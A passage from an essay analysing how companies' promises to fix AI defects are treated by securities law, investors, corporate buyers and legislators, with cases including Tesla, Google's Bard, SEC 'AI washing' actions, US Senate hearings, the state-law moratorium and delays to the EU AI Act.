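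The safe harbour does not cover IPOs, whose buyers have no history of public reports against which to judge the company. It would not have protected a promise about next year's model in Anthropic's prospectus, but it would protect a similar promise made to shareholders now, provided the statement is unrelated to the IPO. Anthropic may therefore give investors more forecasts after the listing than it did before.

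Companies that go public can still rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which a document "bespeaks caution" if its warnings are so specific that no reasonable reader could have been misled by its optimism. In the best-known example, Donald Trump's partnership sold $675 million of bonds in 1988 to complete the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The partnership wrote in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to pay the debt, but the casino did not. A federal appeals court rejected the bondholders' claims in 1993 because the partnership had also warned in detail, in the same prospectus, that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. The court added that a blanket disclaimer would not have been sufficient.

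Warnings protect statements about the future, but a company can't use them to hide something that has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its list of risks had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when it has already happened. The ruling gives AI companies a strong reason to disclose actual break-ins as well as possible ones.

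Courts also dismiss claims based on "puffery", optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Our models keep getting better" would probably qualify, but a promise to halve the error rate on a named test by June would not, so the speaker would need the safe harbour or specific warnings. Specific promises tell investors more but take more care to make safely, so a cautious lawyer will often prefer a vague one.

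### Tesla's shareholders and "AI washing"

Tesla's shareholders tested these rules after years of missed forecasts about self-driving cars. In February 2023, soon after the recall of Full Self-Driving, they sued the company and Elon Musk, arguing that both had overstated what the technology could do and how soon it would work. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case in September 2024. She treated statements about Tesla's plans as protected forecasts and others as vague corporate optimism.

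Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was specific, but shareholders suing over such a forecast may still have to prove that he knew it was false when he made it. Tesla had told California's regulator that the software could not drive autonomously, but that does not prove that Musk expected it to stay that way. Someone who sincerely believes in rapid progress can therefore be wrong every year without committing fraud. The California DMV's case over Tesla's advertising succeeded because it focused on what the cars could do when the advertisements ran.

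The SEC has taken a similar approach to "AI washing", its term for false claims about the use of AI. Its first two cases, in March 2024, concerned investment advisers. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed, but Delphia did not have that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Together they paid $400,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

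In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying that the product removed the need for people to take orders, when people had to help with the vast majority of them. If Presto had admitted this and promised that the next version would need no help, the SEC would have had a much harder case. Enforcement actions like this one discourage companies from denying a defect but do little about a company that admits the defect and is unreasonably optimistic about removing it.

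### When an error moves a share price

The usual example of investors punishing an AI defect is Google's introduction of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement of 6 February 2023 showed the chatbot crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 per cent that day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion.

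Economists would first subtract the movement of the whole market. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.7 per cent on the same day, which leaves roughly six points of the fall to explain. Investors also had other news to react to. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and Google's event in Paris on 8 February offered little in reply. Investors may have feared that Google was losing its lead in search and seen the mistake as a sign of it.

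Microsoft's experience supports that reading. Its Bing demonstration also contained false statements, including invented figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. When these came to light a week later, Microsoft's shares barely moved. If investors had been pricing in hallucination itself, both companies' shares should have fallen. Alphabet's shares had risen back above their earlier level by early April, although Bard still made things up. That recovery doesn't show that investors expected a fix either, since they may have decided that the defect mattered less than they had feared.

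The much larger losses of November 2026 had little to do with errors, as far as anyone has reported. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Doubts about returns could include doubts about reliability, because customers pay less for work they have to check, but nobody has separated the two.

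### When a promise moves a share price

None of this tests whether investors believe companies' promises to fix defects. A test would need a day when a company promised to fix a defect and little else happened that could move its share price.

On 10 October 2024, Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab and forecast unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. Tesla's shares fell almost 9 per cent the next day, while shares in Uber, which would lose business to a successful robotaxi service, rose about 11 per cent. Investors seem to have concluded that the threat to Uber was less immediate than they had thought. Either they doubted the forecast or they had hoped for a bolder one. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so they can fall even when investors believe a company's promise.

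The longer record suggests the opposite. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla "being worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". He had a stake in the claim, but for years investors valued Tesla far above carmakers that sold many more vehicles, which is difficult to explain without some faith in its future technology. They could doubt each date and still believe that Tesla would eventually solve self-driving. This is to be expected from Van Lente's idea of nested promises, since a missed deadline weakens the specific forecast but not the general one.

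Investors have sometimes rewarded companies for associating themselves with a promising technology, even without a promise or evidence of performance. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed their names to internet-style ones in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained an average of 74 per cent, after allowing for the market, over the ten days around the announcement. Those with little internet business gained about as much as the others. However, the market was exceptional, and the study examined name changes rather than forecasts about defects.

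Anthropic's listing is harder to interpret. People bought its shares after the company had warned them at length about misalignment, so they had accepted the risk, ignored it or expected someone to solve it. Revenue growth also gave them an ordinary reason to buy. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. A share price is also a poor measure of fear of extinction, because investors who sell in case AI kills everyone gain nothing if they are right. The price is a better guide to the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and regulation, which would cause losses that investors could avoid by selling.

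### Inside the companies that buy AI

When an AI project fails to deliver, managers, like investors, have to decide whether to continue. The decision often falls to the person who approved the project, who can stop it or tell staff and the board that the next model will do what this one could not.

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students divided research money between two divisions of a fictional company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then saw how the chosen division had performed and allocated another $20 million. When the division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million, and those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9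 million. Both groups faced the same prospects, so the difference came from having made the decision.

These were students, and their project had nothing to do with AI. But a promise of repair could make escalation easier, because it lets a manager say that the original decision was right but early. It also lets the firm blame the model instead of asking whether staff needed the tool or whether the company's records were good enough for it to use, and a new model will fix neither of those problems.

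In a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, 42 per cent had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. The survey cannot show whether they stopped too late or too soon, but it is evidence against the idea that managers simply keep believing the problems will be solved.

Companies that continue a project after a failed trial may have good reasons. Suppose another year of work costs $100,000 and a working system would be worth $500,000. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success within the year is above 20 per cent, even if another failure is more likely. With language models, that chance has often been considerable, as their rapid gains on freelance projects show. A manager who ruled out any further attempts after a failed trial in 2025 would have been wrong to do so, even though the trial's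 results were accurate.

Escalation and a reasonable bet can produce the same budget, so an observer has to look at how the manager decides. A manager making a reasonable bet should be able to estimate the project's chance of success, and should lower that estimate if the project still fails when a new model arrives. A manager justifying an old decision will tend to keep the same estimate after each failure.

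Managers can overlook a cheaper way to make the same bet. If the improvement is supposed to come from the supplier's next model, paying for a project that doesn't work won't make it arrive sooner. The firm can stop the project, keep a set of test cases from its own business, and run each new model on them for a small fraction of the cost. Continuing makes more sense when the firm uses the time to build something it will need anyway, such as clean data or staff who know how to check the output.

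## Regulation: hearings, moratoriums and delayed duties

Legislators, like investors, have to decide how much to trust promises of better models. If a defect will disappear anyway, a law against it may not be worth passing. Critics suspect that companies promise improvement partly to encourage legislators to think this way. Hearings, bills and lobbying papers show which arguments people have used to delay rules, but not what legislators privately believed.

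### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from these hearings for beliefs that technology companies put forward and senators took up. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

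Leach found three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She concludes that these beliefs let the harm AI does now go largely unconsidered, because future benefits are supposed to outweigh it. This argument differs from a promise to fix defects, since a company can hope its models will help cure cancer without promising that they will stop inventing citations. But under both arguments, people are expected to put up with a present harm for the sake of a later model.

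Leach also noticed that senators dropped the qualifications from claims they heard. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company wanted to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people who hear about a technology from its promoters are surer of it than those who build it.

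The study gives examples of each belief but does not count how often witnesses expressed it. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, although she elsewhere counts 21 witnesses. Eight were technology company executives. She also lists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, which would make ten, but both men came to warn about AI.

Some of Leach's conclusions also go further than the testimony. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. Yet in the transcript of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and agreed that it should be able to revoke licences. Leach also quotes Senator Cory Booker's remark that there was no way to put "this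 genie in the bottle" as a sign of resignation. But Booker saw inevitability as a reason to regulate, and had said a few minutes earlier that it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing.

### What witnesses said about known defects

Blumenthal worried that chatbots would answer questions about drug interactions wrongly, and asked Altman whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models. Altman called this a great idea. He then came close to promising a fix, saying "These models are getting more accurate over time." He said the technology was "in its early stages" and still made mistakes, but that users understood where these were likely and knew to check. He gave no error rate, target or date. He also acknowledged that people may check less as the models improve.

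Altman defended releasing products "while these systems are still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that people could discover the systems' limits and decide what rules they needed. Microsoft had used much the same argument for Bing's chatbot a few months earlier. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman said he wanted one "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful systems.

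This division is the best evidence in the hearing that expected progress could make regulation of existing products seem less urgent. Altman wanted the strictest rules for systems that did not exist yet, but he did not ask Congress to leave existing ones alone. He told Senator John Kennedy that independent experts should audit models against specified safety thresholds and "percentages of performance". Near the end of the hearing, he said it was right that most of the discussion had been about current risks.

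Christina Montgomery of IBM was more confident, saying that the systems "are within our control today, as are the solutions". She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency, partly because waiting for one could delay action on present risks. Later she warned against failing to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) volume for July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the company's safety measures "still far from perfect" and said that "private action is not enough". He asked for compulsory testing and auditing of powerful new models.

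Critics also predicted that AI would improve. Marcus said that in 20 years people would look back at the AI of 2023 and think, "Wow, that stuff was really unreliable," but he still wanted a safety review before any company released a system to 100 million people.

Former employees of the companies testified at the last hearing, in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, told the senators to expect the company to say that it was improving, but he doubted it would be ready in time. He saw this as a reason for the government to act.

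### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now named after him. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who made a similar point the same year, that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology.

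Supporters of early regulation stress the harm of acting late. At the first hearing, they kept returning to social media and to Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law had no expiry date and was still in force thirty years later. Senator Richard Durbin recalled that the government's instinct had been to give the new industry "some breathing space and see what happens". Having seen the harm to children, he did not want to repeat this. Marcus said that with social media, "many unfortunate decisions got locked in".

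Opponents stress how little anyone knows at the start. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might still regulate it in a way that hurt it. James Lewis makes a broader argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute. He places fear of AI in a series of failed panics, from predictions of famine to peak oil, and warns that exaggerated fear leads to rules that hold back the economy. He mocks a forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions by citing 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

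The argument for waiting because a technology's harms are unknown is also weaker when the defects are known. People have already learned that chatbots state falsehoods and that hiring software can discriminate, so by waiting they would learn how fast these harms shrink, not whether they exist. When companies promise a fix, they answer that question in advance, which lets someone accept that a defect is real and still argue for waiting.

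Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistaken, rather than always acting early or always acting late. By that standard, both rules and bans on rules are better with a review date than if they are permanent.

### The American moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban, whose text Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, covered any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws.

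OpenAI had asked for something similar in a March submission to the White House. It wanted relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued mainly that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down and that China would benefit.

Altman and three other executives made the same case in the Senate on 8 May. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who described a choice between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Fortune (2025) contrasted the hearing's theme of winning a global race with Altman's earlier proposal for a licensing agency, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable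 shift in posture".

The technology had become more capable, the government had changed hands, and a strong Chinese model had appeared in January. Each of these explains the shift better than improved reliability does, because OpenAI had reported three weeks before the hearing that its newest models hallucinated more than their predecessor on the company's own test.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A compromise five-year moratorium had just collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, one of its negotiators, withdrew her support. She said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. She was objecting to a different promise, that federal rules would replace the state ones at some unstated date.

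Amodei used the speed of progress as an argument against the moratorium, which would have banned state AI laws for ten years. In The New York Times that June, he called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument" and expected AI to change so much within two years that nobody could plan for ten. Someone who promises rapid improvement could oppose it for the same reason. The ban would have lasted through many generations of models, and if the systems of 2027 will differ greatly from those of 2025, legislators need to be free to respond to them.

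Supporters of the ban made another attempt in November, described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but it also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the government considered onerous. The order gave three main reasons: that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some states were forcing ideological bias into models; and that some state laws reached beyond state borders. It also described the United States as in the earliest days of a technological revolution, but to stress the race with rival countries, not to excuse faulty products.

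An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months after President Trump issued an order to block state AI regulations, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

A draft House bill of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would suspend some state AI laws in exchange for federal duties on large developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the suspension would last three years instead of ten. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would cover laws on the development of models, and large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading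 laboratories would face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

This draft is easier to defend than the 2025 moratorium because the freeze is shorter and companies would have duties while it lasted. But three years is a long time for somebody harmed by an existing product, especially if the federal duties concern catastrophes and the harm is a false statement or an unfair rejection.

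In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal law by late October, and a court fight over Colorado's AI law was under way. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to remain, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

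### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

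These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI company Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. They complained that unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The next day a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said there would be no pause or grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay.

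The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an approved one can presume it meets the law. European standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline, and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise the rules. The Commission argued that companies would face higher costs than lawmakers had intended if the duties began before the standards and authorities were in place. It presented the package as a way to simplify EU rules and help European firms compete.

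Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had gone further in September 2025, when he wanted the high-risk stage paused until people better understood its drawbacks. His position applied the argument from ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma to the law instead of the technology.

The table sorts the reasons in these documents and speeches.

| Reason for waiting | US ban on state laws | EU delay |
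|---|---|---|
| The defects will soon disappear | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
| The technology is young, or the effects of the rules are unknown | Minor, in the executive order | Draghi's reason for a pause |
| Competition with other countries | Central | Central to the companies' letter |
| Conflicting or overlapping rules | Central | In the companies' letter |
| Missing technical standards | Not a stated reason | The Commission's main reason |

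There is little evidence in either case for the simple form of the suspicion, that promises to fix AI's defects delay regulation. People who wanted to wait cited China, compliance costs and unfinished standards. They may have accepted the delay more easily because they expected AI to improve, but an unstated belief is hard to detect, and the reasons they gave are enough to explain both decisions.

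The Commission did promise to fix a problem in its own work, saying that the standards would be ready later. Under its first proposal, the duties would have started once standards and guidance were available, or on the present dates at the latest. The final law starts them on those dates regardless. This makes the promise easier to check but does not guarantee that the standards will exist by then.

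People who apply for jobs and loans bear the harm in the meantime. Some of that harm may continue after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A later start therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to these systems.

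The same amendment shows that lawmakers can act quickly on a present harm. It banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nobody needed a technical standard to recognise that harm, and nobody could plausibly argue that a better model would remove it.

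### Rules that may soon be out of date

Even people who distrust AI companies can argue for waiting, because AI changes faster than legislatures work, and a law may describe a defect that has gone by the time the law takes effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. If a 2023 law had required a particular method of checking for invented references, it would now add cost for little benefit, since the newest models rarely produce them, and it might discourage developers from finding a better method.

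Poorly chosen thresholds can become just as outdated. Altman told the Senate that the computing power used to train a model was the easiest test of whether it needed a licence, but that the threshold would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. He and Marcus also agreed that heavy rules could shut out small companies, which cannot spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of customers. If the defect then disappears, the rule may still protect large companies from competition.

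These are good reasons not to write today's engineering into law, but weaker reasons for having no duties at all, because of when the harm occurs. Suppose a defect harms people at a rate of 1,000 a year now, and the rate halves every year. It will harm about 1,440 people in total, about 870 of them (60 per cent) in the first 16 months. If the rate stayed at 1,000 a year for ten years, only 13 per cent of the harm would fall in those months. So the faster a defect shrinks, the larger the share of its remaining harm that occurs during a delay. If repair is as rapid as promised, a late rule would prevent little harm, which increases the relative advantage of a prompt one. Whether the prompt rule is justified depends on how serious the harm is, and on whether growing use cancels the improvement.

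Legislators can also tie a duty to measured performance. They could require, for example, that a chatbot sold for advice on medicines give dangerous answers to no more than one question in 1,000, on a test that an independent laboratory sets and regularly changes. A company whose next model met the limit would pay for little more than the test, so companies that sincerely expect to fix the defect should expect the duty to cost them little. If the model failed, the company would have to improve it or stop selling it for that purpose. The rule need not mention how the model works, so a new method would not make it obsolete.

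Performance is difficult to measure because companies can design a product to pass a known test, as they did with low-tar cigarettes. The EU's law already contains a modest duty of this kind, which requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use, but the Omnibus postponed it. The Commission's complaint about missing standards has merit, because regulators need agreed measurements before they can enforce a performance limit fairly. But the standards bodies could finish some tests before others, and lawmakers could have kept the original date for duties that need no test, such as keeping records.

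At the first hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed another approach, letting people harmed by AI sue the company. A model that causes less harm should produce fewer successful claims, so a company's liability would fall as it fixed defects, and Congress would not have to forecast anything. However, a court acts only after somebody is hurt, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

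### Companies that ask for regulation

AI companies have asked for regulation, which they would have little reason to do if they promised repairs mainly to prevent it. Durbin told the witnesses in May 2023 that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". That September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer asked a closed meeting, mostly of technology chief executives, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. According to his account, cited in Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, everyone raised a hand. Doing so did not commit them to any particular rule, and some of the same executives opposed strict rules two years later.

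Anthropic's 2026 proposal is better evidence because it was a written bill. On 16 October Politico published the confidential text, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Under the bill, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

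The bill is evidence against the idea that the industry simply wants to be left alone. It also shows that a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version it finds acceptable. Under this bill, the government would have to prove quickly that a system is dangerous, even though the company understands the system better. In aviation the burden of proof falls on the manufacturer, and Altman's 2023 licensing scheme would have put it on the developer.

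On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Some critics say that companies use such warnings to advertise their products' power.

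The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private parties who sue under California's main unfair competition law have generally had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has not happened. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole field of research. Even so, the suit gives companies' lawyers a reason to want fewer public warnings, or to want each one to come with an assurance that the company is solving the problem.
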